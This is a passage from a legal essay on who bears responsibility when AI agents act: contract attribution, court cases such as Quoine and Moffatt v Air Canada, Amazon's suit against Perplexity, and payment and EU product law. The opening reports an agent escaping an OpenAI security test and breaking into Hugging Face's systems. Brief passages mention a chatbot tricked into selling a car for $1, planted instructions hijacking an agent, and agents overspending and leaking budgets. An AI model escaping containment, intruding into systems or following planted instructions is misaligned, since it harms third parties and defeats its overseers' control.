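DeBardeleben argues that the consequences of an agent's actions always fall on the people and institutions around it, so it matters who those people are. In July 2026 an agent escaped from an internal OpenAI security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent. No one had directed each action, but people at OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben looks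 for accountability in those decisions, made before the agent acted.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* separates having to explain a harm from deserving blame for it. The person who set the agent's terms has to explain the harm even if they did everything right. They deserve blame if they wrote careless terms or skipped the reviews. If the terms were sound and the software failed to follow them, the provider has to answer for it.

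This division is fair to the supervisor only if they had some say over the terms. An employee who is simply given the agents, the risk score and a quota of 120 reviews had no such say. The wholesaler's records should therefore show which transactions the supervisor reviewed, who set the quota, and whether the supervisor had the power to stop the agents.

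## When the law treats an agent's act as a person's act

The wholesaler's records can show who reviewed a purchase, but if a seller sues over one, the court must first decide whose purchase it was. Lawyers call this step attribution, which means treating an agent's act as the act of a particular person or company. If a glove supplier cannot attribute an order to the dental practice, it has no contract with the practice and no claim for the price.

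### Contracts that no person has read

The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 addressed part of this problem. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or similar automated tool that independently starts an action or responds to an electronic record, at least partly without a person reviewing it at the time. Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress left courts to decide when an action meets that condition.

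The states' Uniform Electronic Transactions Act goes further by allowing two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. A person is responsible for an electronic record if it was their own act, which the other side can prove with any evidence, including evidence that a security check worked. The official comments describe an electronic agent as the tool of the person using it and count what it does as that person's act. In 1999, the drafters considered that software might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

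The Act lets a buyer back out of a mistaken automated purchase only if the buyer reports the error promptly, takes reasonable steps to return the goods, and has not benefited from them. The right covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's system, such as a manager who types 100 boxes instead of 10 on a supplier's website. If the manager's own agent orders the 100 boxes, no individual has made an error at the checkout, so the practice would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

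Another rule in the Act may suit companies whose agents trade with each other. If two parties agree on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, the party that followed it can undo any mistake the other would have caught by doing the same.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the user is not responsible if they could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user would not expect it.

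Gilbert + Tobin also describes how someone persuaded a General Motors dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new car. The buyer must have known that the dealer did not expect this. But the dealer may have been able to expect it, because people routinely try to trick public chatbots. As it becomes better known that AI systems do strange things, companies will find it harder to argue that any particular strange act was unexpected.

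### An agent that accepts a year of deliveries

Suppose the practice's agent, told to spend up to $1,500 on gloves and masks, finds a cheap supplier and accepts terms the manager has never seen. The terms commit the practice to monthly deliveries for a year, with a $300 fee for cancelling.

If the agent is a tool, like a pen or a browser, then the practice itself accepted the terms. People can already be bound by online terms they have not read, generally as long as the website gave reasonable notice and they did something to show they agreed. Here, the notice reached only the software. A strict court might say that a buyer who shops with software takes the risk that it will not pass the terms on.

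If the agent is more like a human representative, the court would look at its authority. Baker McKenzie distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives expressly or by implication, from apparent authority, which exists when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. An instruction to buy gloves implies permission to accept ordinary delivery terms, but probably not to make a year's commitment.

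The supplier could still argue that the agent had apparent authority. It would have to point to something the practice did, because an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. If the practice gave the agent its trade account and a company card with no visible limit, the supplier has a decent argument. The argument is much weaker if the agent presented a signed mandate for one purchase of up to $1,500, since the supplier could have read the limit. A mandate may therefore matter in court even if it did not prevent the purchase.

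Agency law traditionally requires the agent to be a legal person, which software is not. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz, whom Gilbert + Tobin quotes, proposes that courts treat algorithms as "constructive agents", applying the rules on authority to them without treating them as persons for any other purpose. Scholz also doubts that a vague instruction shows enough intention to support a contract, which is a problem for the tool theory when an agent has a lot to decide.

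Another scholar, Oliver, thinks all this is unnecessary. In Oliver's view, anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts has offered to deal on whatever terms the program offers. A court then need not ask what the program believed or intended, but the agent could commit the practice to almost any terms.

| Approach | Does the year's commitment bind the practice? | What the court would examine |
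|---|---|---|
| Tool | Probably | Whether the supplier gave reasonable notice of its terms |
| Representative | Only if the agent had actual or apparent authority | The manager's instructions, and what the practice showed the supplier |
| Open offer | Yes | Whether the practice set the agent up to make contracts |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Yes, unless the surprise exception applies | What the practice could expect, and what the supplier knew about that |

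Treating the agent as a representative gives the most sensible result for the practice but leaves the supplier exposed. When a human representative exceeds their authority, the other side can usually claim compensation from the representative personally. An AI agent has no money to pay compensation, so if the court finds that it had no authority, the supplier loses the contract and has no representative to sue instead. Suppliers would have good reason to insist on seeing a mandate, or to refuse to deal with agents at all.

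### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Contract law sometimes depends on what a party knew. In many countries, a seller who makes an obvious mistake about the terms can escape the contract if the buyer knew about it. *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case, shows how a court can apply such a rule when both sides use software.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a technical fault cut the exchange off from outside price data. Without enough prices to work from, B2C2's program offered ether, another cryptocurrency, at a price its programmer had set in advance. That price was 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. The fault also made some customers who had traded with borrowed money appear unable to cover their debts, so software began closing their positions at the best price available, which was B2C2's.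 B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. As Gilbert + Tobin explains, Quoine argued that human traders would have realised the price was a mistake, so the court should attribute the same knowledge to the people behind the programs. The courts disagreed. Because the programs were deterministic, doing exactly what their code specified, the courts considered what the programmer knew. B2C2's programmer had not set the fallback price in order to exploit somebody's mistake. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling.

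One of the five appeal judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have seen a fundamental error.

The majority's approach works less well for a language model, because no programmer chose the price it accepts. Suppose a supplier lists a case of gloves at $1.20 instead of $120, and the practice's agent buys 50 cases. The model's developer has never heard of the supplier, and the manager was asleep. If only human knowledge counts, the practice could argue that nobody on its side knew about the mistake and try to keep $6,000 worth of gloves for $60.

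Mance's test works better here, because any competent buyer would have noticed the price. It also removes an incentive to stay ignorant. Under the majority's approach, a company could profit from other people's mistakes by making sure no employee looked at what its agents were buying.

### A company that disowned its chatbot

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) concerns a company's responsibility for what its software tells customers. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, so Air Canada refused the refund.

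A tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for the information it gave customers there, as it was on any other page. The tribunal also held that Moffatt, the customer, had no duty to check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

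Gilbert + Tobin notes that Quoine and Air Canada each wanted the court to treat software as more than a tool, for opposite reasons. Quoine wanted the programs' supposed knowledge to count against the people using them, while Air Canada wanted to avoid responsibility for its own program.

*Moffatt* has limited weight as a precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The claim was also for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot could commit the airline to a new fare. Only one company was behind the chatbot, whereas a shopping agent may involve a user, a developer and a merchant that never agreed to deal with the agent.

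### Amazon's case against a shopping agent

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. After blocking attempts and a cease-and-desist letter failed, Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that threatened its advertising and upselling.

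Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, and on a similar California statute. Perplexity's customers had permission to use their own accounts and had delegated the task to the Assistant, so the dispute was partly about whether their permission was enough to authorize the Assistant's access.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney decided that it was not, at least for now, and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook through its customers' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems, and from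 creating or using accounts to do so. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

The injunction never took effect. Chesney gave Perplexity a week to ask the Ninth Circuit for help, and that court suspended the order until it could hear the appeal. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy complained in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026) that Chesney had ignored the new feature of the case, the software's role as the user's delegated representative.

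At the hearing in June, the appeal judges were unsure how to describe the Assistant. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could be seen as handing a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a wire report on Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

### Why the software's design decided the appeal

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either statute, because Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

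The court began with the wording of the federal law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That means a person or an organisation, and the judges described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it was. They took "access" to mean entering a computer system, so they had to find out whose machines were communicating with Amazon's. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out the sequence:

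1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. Comet, running on the user's own computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers reply with instructions on how to navigate the page.
5. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

On this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges also concluded that the user was using the Assistant, and rejected the idea that Perplexity had used it as its own tool to enter Amazon's computers.

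The court also distinguished *Power Ventures* on this ground, since the company in that case had caused messages to be sent on Facebook itself. The argument there was mostly about permission, and the judges assumed without much analysis that the company had gained access. The court found the Assistant closer to a browser extension in an earlier case that collected data already on users' computers, although the Assistant did more than the extension.

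Another reason the judges read the law narrowly was that it creates crimes as well as civil claims, and courts are supposed to resolve doubts about criminal statutes in favour of defendants. Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. California's statute defines access more broadly, but it also concerns the person who gains or causes the access, so the claim under it failed for the same reason.

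The court also thought the practical considerations favoured Perplexity. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a shopper, but the judges considered this weak evidence of harm to Amazon, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, thinks the ruling makes legal and technical sense. Asking whose computer gained access suits a law against breaking into computers, but it would be an odd general test of responsibility, because Perplexity's servers computed the steps for navigating the store, while the user may only have typed a request for towels. If an agent had made the same choices from a browser in its developer's data centre, the outcome could have been different, because the developer's machines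 would have contacted Amazon. Wilson Sonsini already advises companies that run agents to avoid such direct connections.

Copyright courts have struggled with a similar problem. The blog internetcases compares the ruling with cases about automated copying. In those cases, courts have been more willing to hold an operator responsible if it built the system to produce the illegal result, even when a customer pressed the button. The blog describes Perplexity as closer to the operator of a neutral service.

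### What Amazon can still do

The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. They did not decide whether Perplexity had permission to use the site, or whether Amazon could prove the $5,000 loss that the federal law requires. They also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as accessing a website, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). Claims outside the two anti-hacking statutes could continue. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the court judged only Amazon's chances of success on the evidence so far.

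The part of the ruling that may matter most to shoppers is a footnote, where the judges wrote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service with users. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the passage in comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), and asks where the ruling leaves those users. If the shopper is the one accessing Amazon, the shopper may also be the one breaking its terms. Goldman is concerned that shoppers could unknowingly take on legal risk if every website could forbid agents in its small print, but he also recognizes that websites need some way to keep out hostile software.

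On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against the unintended consequences of AI agents, according to MLex (2026). On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon then relied more heavily on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on the finding that those servers never contacted Amazon directly, so proof that they did would badly weaken the ruling.

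Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. In a pop-up, Amazon told shoppers that continued access by an unauthorized agent broke the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see people's passwords. Whichever company is right, Amazon sends the warning to customers, who have a contract with Amazon but probably don't know how Muse identifies itself.

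### Harm to someone with no contract

An agent can also harm people its user never dealt with. Suppose the practice's agent, looking for cheap masks, checks a small shop's prices thousands of times a minute and knocks its website offline for a day. The shop has no contract with the practice, so it would have to sue under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence.

California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, would apply to both the practice and the companies behind the agent. They would keep their other defences. The practice could argue that the website crashed for an unrelated reason, or that nobody could have foreseen the crash. It could also argue that others share the fault, such as the app company that let the agent send so many requests or the shop that ignored warnings about its server. The shop would still have to prove its case.

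Vicarious liability might make that easier. Under this rule an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. A bakery whose driver negligently hits a cyclist on a delivery round has to pay, however well it trained the driver. But the rule normally requires the employee to have done something wrong, and it is far from clear what being careless or lying on purpose would mean for a language model.

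In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a way to close a gap in the many legal rules that depend on intention or knowledge. They assume that AI programs have no intentions of their own, so companies could escape these rules by giving the work to software. For example, a US politician who sues for defamation usually has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invented the statement, there may be no such speaker.

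Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge what AI programs do by objective standards. A court could ask whether the behaviour was reasonable, presume that a program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or sometimes impose liability without fault. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would be responsible for meeting the standard. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

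For the mask order, a court would compare the agent with a careful human buyer, who would not have loaded the same page thousands of times a minute. The court would not need to determine the model's state of mind. Mance's dissent in *Quoine* follows much the same reasoning, and so does *Moffatt*, where the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, without examining the chatbot's state of mind. This approach also avoids the question of whether AI agents should become legal persons that people can sue.

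### When the principal could not have known

The main objection is that the principal may have had no way to foresee or prevent what the agent did. It is fair to hold a bakery responsible for its drivers partly because the bakery chooses, trains and supervises them. The practice can choose an app and write an instruction, but it can't inspect the model or see how often the model contacts a website. The practice would have a strong argument because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, the law seldom makes people liable for what they could not foresee or control.

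The strength of that argument depends on what exactly the practice had to foresee. Gilbert + Tobin cites a study in which shopping agents bought phones for well above the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, and closer to 20% when the budget was mid-range. The agents also routinely revealed the budget to sellers despite instructions to keep it private. Anyone who had read the study could expect some purchases to go wrong, even though nobody could have predicted which ones. A user who then gave a similar agent a card with no limit would struggle to argue that an overspend was unforeseeable.

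Few users will have read the study, though, and crashing a website is a stranger mistake than overspending. The app company is better placed to expect it, because it can see how its agents behave across thousands of customers. It could also cap the number of requests each agent sends. The objection is therefore a good reason not to hold the user solely responsible, but a much weaker reason to excuse everyone involved.

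It is strongest when the practice, the app company and the developer were all careful and the agent still did something none of them had reason to expect. A court applying a standard of reasonable care would then find nobody at fault. Unless the law imposed liability without fault, the shop would have to absorb a day's lost sales.

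## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake

Buyers can lose money through their own agents' mistakes even when nobody has broken a contract. In Wagman's example of the $5,000 holiday, the family had authorised every payment but ended up with the wrong weekend, a distant hotel and no checked bags. Suppose moving the flights to the right weekend costs $900. The family has already paid, so it bears that cost unless it can get someone else to pay.

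### Whom the family could ask for the $900

There is no settled rule on who should pay, so the family can make a case against almost everyone involved, and each of them has a fairly good defense.

| Party | The family's best argument | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Its agent ignored the dates the family gave | Its terms probably disclaim the agent's mistakes |
| Airline | Its own agent hid the removal of the checked bags | It supplied the flights that the family's agent ordered |
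| Booking platform | It ranked a hotel highly because the hotel paid | The family would have to prove that this changed the agent's choice |
| Card issuer | The family never authorised flights on that weekend | The family let the agent use the card |
| Model developer | Its model misread the instruction | It may have no contract with the family |

What the family told the agent matters in all of these claims. If the family gave the exact dates, the agent disobeyed. If they asked for "a long weekend in June", the agent had to guess, and the provider can say the family should have been clearer.

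Cancelling quickly may be the cheapest remedy. US airlines generally have to offer a free 24-hour cancellation or hold period on tickets bought directly from them at least a week before departure. Cancelling in that period would save the family the $900, but only if somebody read the confirmation email that day.

### Why the bank would probably refuse

In the US, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit what a customer can lose to unauthorised payments and require the bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorised.

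Someone whose debit card is stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of finding out. The limit rises to $500 if they take longer, and there is no limit on losses that occur more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the theft. With a credit card, the limit is $50.

These limits probably don't protect the family. Under Regulation E, a customer who gives another person a card or password is liable for what that person does with it, even if that person exceeds their instructions, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. The limit on credit card losses does not apply if the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card.

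Lawyers disagree about how well these exceptions fit software. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper based on a symposium of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, calls their application to AI agents "unclear, at best". The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes the dispute between user and bank as largely settled. In the firm's view, a user who gives credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for what follows, unless the bank ignored a revocation or broke its own security procedures.

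Goodwin's reading looks stronger in the holiday case, because the bank has a defence whichever way a court views the agent. If the agent is a tool, the family made the payments itself. If the court instead focuses on the company behind the agent, the family gave that company access to its card.

The association's doubts are more convincing when someone hijacks the agent. A thief who plants instructions in a hotel listing never had the family's permission, and Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised if a thief gained access to the account through fraud. It is less clear whether this rule covers a thief who controls the agent without obtaining the card details.

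### Why the type of card matters

Credit cards give buyers more protection than debit cards when a seller fails to deliver. Under Regulation Z, a credit card customer can dispute a charge for goods or services that did not arrive as agreed. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has a list of errors that mostly concerns the transfer itself. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) gives unauthorised and incorrect transfers as examples. A debit card customer whose hotel has no room therefore relies mainly on the card network's rules. These may allow a chargeback, which reverses the payment and usually takes the money back from the merchant.

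None of this helps with flights that the airline supplied as ordered. If an agent chooses how to pay, its choice may also determine the family's rights. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower costs may use new payment systems, including some based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections. An agent could save $20 on a $2,600 hotel bill and leave the family with no way to dispute the charge.

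An expert interviewed for Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* suggests giving an agent its own bank account with a small balance. This common advice caps the loss but has a similar drawback, because a debit payment carries weaker legal rights than a credit card purchase. Businesses have even less protection. The dental practice could not use Regulation E, which covers only accounts held for personal, family or household purposes.

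### Banks are choosing sides

In November 2026 Wells Fargo told customers that they were responsible for how their agents handled their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). California is examining whether such terms unfairly put losses on customers, PYMNTS reports in *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). A bank can't use its terms to take away rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, but this doesn't help a customer whose agent makes a mistake the Act doesn't cover.

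Other banks have kept agents out. Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, and JPMorgan Chase said in October that it would block them too. Bank of America is restricting access while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises, as Albu reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Liability may not be the only reason, since US lenders have also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would benefit customers but cost banks money.

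At the November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Applying the attorney's rule would require evidence of both. If an agent booked a family's holiday for the wrong weekend, the rule would cover the loss if the family had specified the dates, but it would not cover a hotel far from the beach if they had only hoped to be near it.

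The attorney's view is not yet law. In June, New York's financial regulator was still working out how its existing consumer protections should apply to purchases made by agents, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*.

### American Express's promise to cover agents' errors

American Express announced in April 2026 that it would protect customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. It described the protection as a future benefit and had not yet finished its specification for registering agents. By November, Kiplinger listed American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases.

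The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are narrower than the announcement suggests. The protection covers US credit cards that American Express issues. The agent must be registered with the company and must have sent it a statement of what the customer wanted, authenticated by the customer. A purchase counts as an error if it deviates from that statement. The customer must first try to return the purchase, if possible. American Express then covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused.

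If the authenticated statement included the dates, the family would have a good claim for the flights. It would probably have none for the hotel, because American Express may refuse a claim when the request was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A claim for the bags would depend on whether the family mentioned them. The promise therefore covers roughly the mistakes that a well-written mandate can already catch, and the family bears the loss from mistakes that depend on the agent's judgement.

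The promise also costs American Express little at the moment. When the company announced it, Fortune (2026) noted that relatively few people were using agents to buy things. American Express can change the terms at any time, so its promise will be more informative once it has paid many claims.

### The same holiday in Britain or the EU

European payment law draws a similar distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. However, a customer who loses a card may have to bear up to €50 of the loss (£35 in the UK), and a customer who was grossly negligent may have to bear all of it. A family that authorised the agent to pay would face much the same argument as in the US.

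The EU and the UK also have a rule that might help users of open mandates. A buyer has eight weeks to ask for a refund of an authorised card payment if the authorisation did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than the buyer could reasonably have expected. The rule suits cases such as a hotel adding an unexpected charge after checkout. It could apply to an agent that spent far more than usual, but probably not to the holiday, which came in under its $5,000 budget.

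British credit card customers have a stronger right against the card company. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the company shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 but no more than £30,000. If the airline's agent had misled the family's agent about the bags, the family could claim from the card company as well as the airline. The claim would be harder if the family had paid an AI company that then paid the airline, because the law requires a link between the card company and the seller.

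The UK also makes banks reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) recommended the UK as an example for US lawmakers and argued that splitting liability between the two banks leads them to do more to protect consumers. The scheme covers only fraud, so it would not reimburse an honest mistake about dates.

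The EU's package travel rules come closest to covering the family's complaint. A trader that agrees to arrange a package is liable for booking errors unless they were caused by the traveller or by extraordinary and unavoidable circumstances. A travel company could hardly avoid this liability by having software make the booking. It is much less certain that the provider of a general-purpose agent has agreed to arrange a package when the agent buys a flight from one company and a room from another.

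### How companies pass the loss to one another

Agent providers often disclaim liability in their contracts with users. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a term putting all responsibility on the user may be unenforceable if a court finds it unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. But the user would still have to spend time and money challenging it. Many online services require arbitration and bar customers from bringing claims together, and participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims on those terms.

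Companies also use indemnities, in which one promises to cover another's losses. A capped indemnity works well for occasional mistakes, but it covers little of the loss when every copy of an agent makes the same mistake at once. Suppose a travel app refunds the family's $900, and the developer of the underlying model has agreed to cover the app's losses from misread instructions, up to $50,000 a year. If a faulty update puts 1,000 families on the wrong flights, the app owes $900,000 and can recover only $50,000.

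These contracts do not determine what the family can claim. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted in Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), warns that an agreement between two businesses about who bears a loss does not bind consumers or regulators. A court may also look closely at a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent. For instance, a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a hiring software vendor, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it.

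A family without a useful contract could sue for negligence, arguing that the provider should have tested how its agent reads dates. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard of care to rise as the industry settles on normal safeguards, so a company that skips a date check today may look careless in two years. But US courts often refuse to award tort damages for purely financial losses, especially those caused by a disappointing product. This is a serious obstacle for the family because the mistake caused no injury or property damage.

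### What the new EU product law leaves out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless, and they can't exclude their liability to an injured person by contract. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

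The Directive sounds ideal for the holiday until one checks which losses it covers.

| What the agent does | Could the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Books the wrong weekend, costing $900 to fix | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Books a disappointing hotel | No, unless it causes medically recognised psychological harm |
| Deletes the family's photos | Yes, if a defect in the software caused it |
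| Orders an unsuitable charger that sets fire to the kitchen | Possibly, if the agent was defective and its choice caused the fire |
| Corrupts the dental practice's stock records | No, because the practice uses the data professionally |

Most shopping mistakes cost only money, so the Directive doesn't cover them. It will matter more for agents that buy medicines or control equipment.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped with some of the other claims. It was meant to make fault-based claims easier, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's failure had caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Families in the EU have to rely on national law and on consumer rules for digital services.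 Those rules can entitle a customer to a price reduction when a service does not work as promised, but a reduction on a $20 subscription would not cover the cost of the flights.

### Who could prevent the mistake most cheaply

Wagman suggests settling in advance who should pay, for example by asking which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this test famous in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The idea is that the law should put the loss on that party, because people take more care when they have to pay for the results.

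Suppose 2% of bookings have an error that costs $900, an average of $18 per booking. The provider can run an automated check for $0.10 that stops 80% of errors. This saves $14.40 and leaves an average loss of $3.60. The user can then spend a minute, worth $1, reading the booking. If this stops 90% of the remaining errors, it saves another $3.24, so both checks are worth making.

| Who checks | Cost of checking | Average loss that remains | Total per booking |
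|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Provider only | $0.10 | $3.60 | $3.70 |
| User only | $1.00 | $1.80 | $2.80 |
| Both | $1.10 | $0.36 | $1.46 |

If the provider refunds every error in full, the user has no financial reason to spend a minute checking, and the total cost is $3.70. If the user bears every loss, the provider may skip its check unless it fears for its reputation, and the total cost is $2.80 if it does skip. Putting the whole loss on one party can therefore nearly double the total cost, or more than double it, even when that party has the cheapest check.

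Splitting the loss can keep both the user and the provider careful. If the user bears $300 of each error and the provider bears $600, the user's check saves the user $1.08 on average, just over its cost. The provider's check still saves the provider $0.96 when the user also checks. Another option is to refund users in full only if they checked, but checking is difficult to prove because a click on "approve" does not show that the user read the dates.

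The case for making users bear part of the loss depends on how well they catch errors. The user's $1 check is worthwhile only if it stops at least 28% of the errors that get past the provider. The paid testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the $1 holiday check would save only $0.49, so it would be better to skip it and make the provider bear the whole loss.

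A family probably knows its own holiday dates better than those testers knew the commands they were approving. It might well catch a booking for the wrong weekend but miss a line about baggage on the third screen. A sensible rule could have the user share the loss from mistakes that the app displayed prominently, and the provider bear the full loss from others. Only providers see enough bookings to measure how often users catch each kind of mistake.

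### What the switch to chip cards can teach

The card industry has shifted fraud losses to change behaviour before. When criminals copied the magnetic stripe of a US payment card, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. In October 2015 the card networks changed their rules so that a shop generally bore the loss if the customer's card had a chip that the shop's terminal couldn't read. This gave shops a strong reason to buy terminals that could read chips.

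Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded to chip readers was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Some criminals moved to online fraud, which chips did not prevent, so the fall in counterfeit fraud overstates the benefit.

Card networks could write a similar rule for agents. A provider that sent no signed mandate would pay for purchases the buyer disputed. If the provider sent a mandate but the merchant didn't check the basket against it, the merchant would pay. The Consumer Bankers Association describes a related proposal, modelled on the governance of chip standards, in which only certified agents could connect to payment networks and merchants' checkouts.

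The chip rule was easy to apply because a terminal either could read a chip or couldn't. It is almost as easy to establish whether a merchant checked the mandate, but harder to decide whether a hotel was near enough to the beach. If everyone in the holiday example had adopted the new system and the purchase met the mandate's terms, a similar rule would leave the loss with the family. It would reduce disputes over missing evidence but do much less about poor judgement.

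Wagman thinks private standards are a weak way to allocate losses because every company writing them would rather someone else paid. There are already signs of this, with banks writing terms that make customers responsible and Meta helping to produce an industry white paper on agents' liability, which FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* describes. But the chip liability shift was also a private rule. It worked because the card networks had power over banks and shops that needed to take cards, and they have some of the same power over agents that need card tokens. The families who use those agents have no comparable influence over the rules, so a network rule is more likely to settle disputes among companies than to protect customers from those companies.

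### What a duty of loyalty would cost

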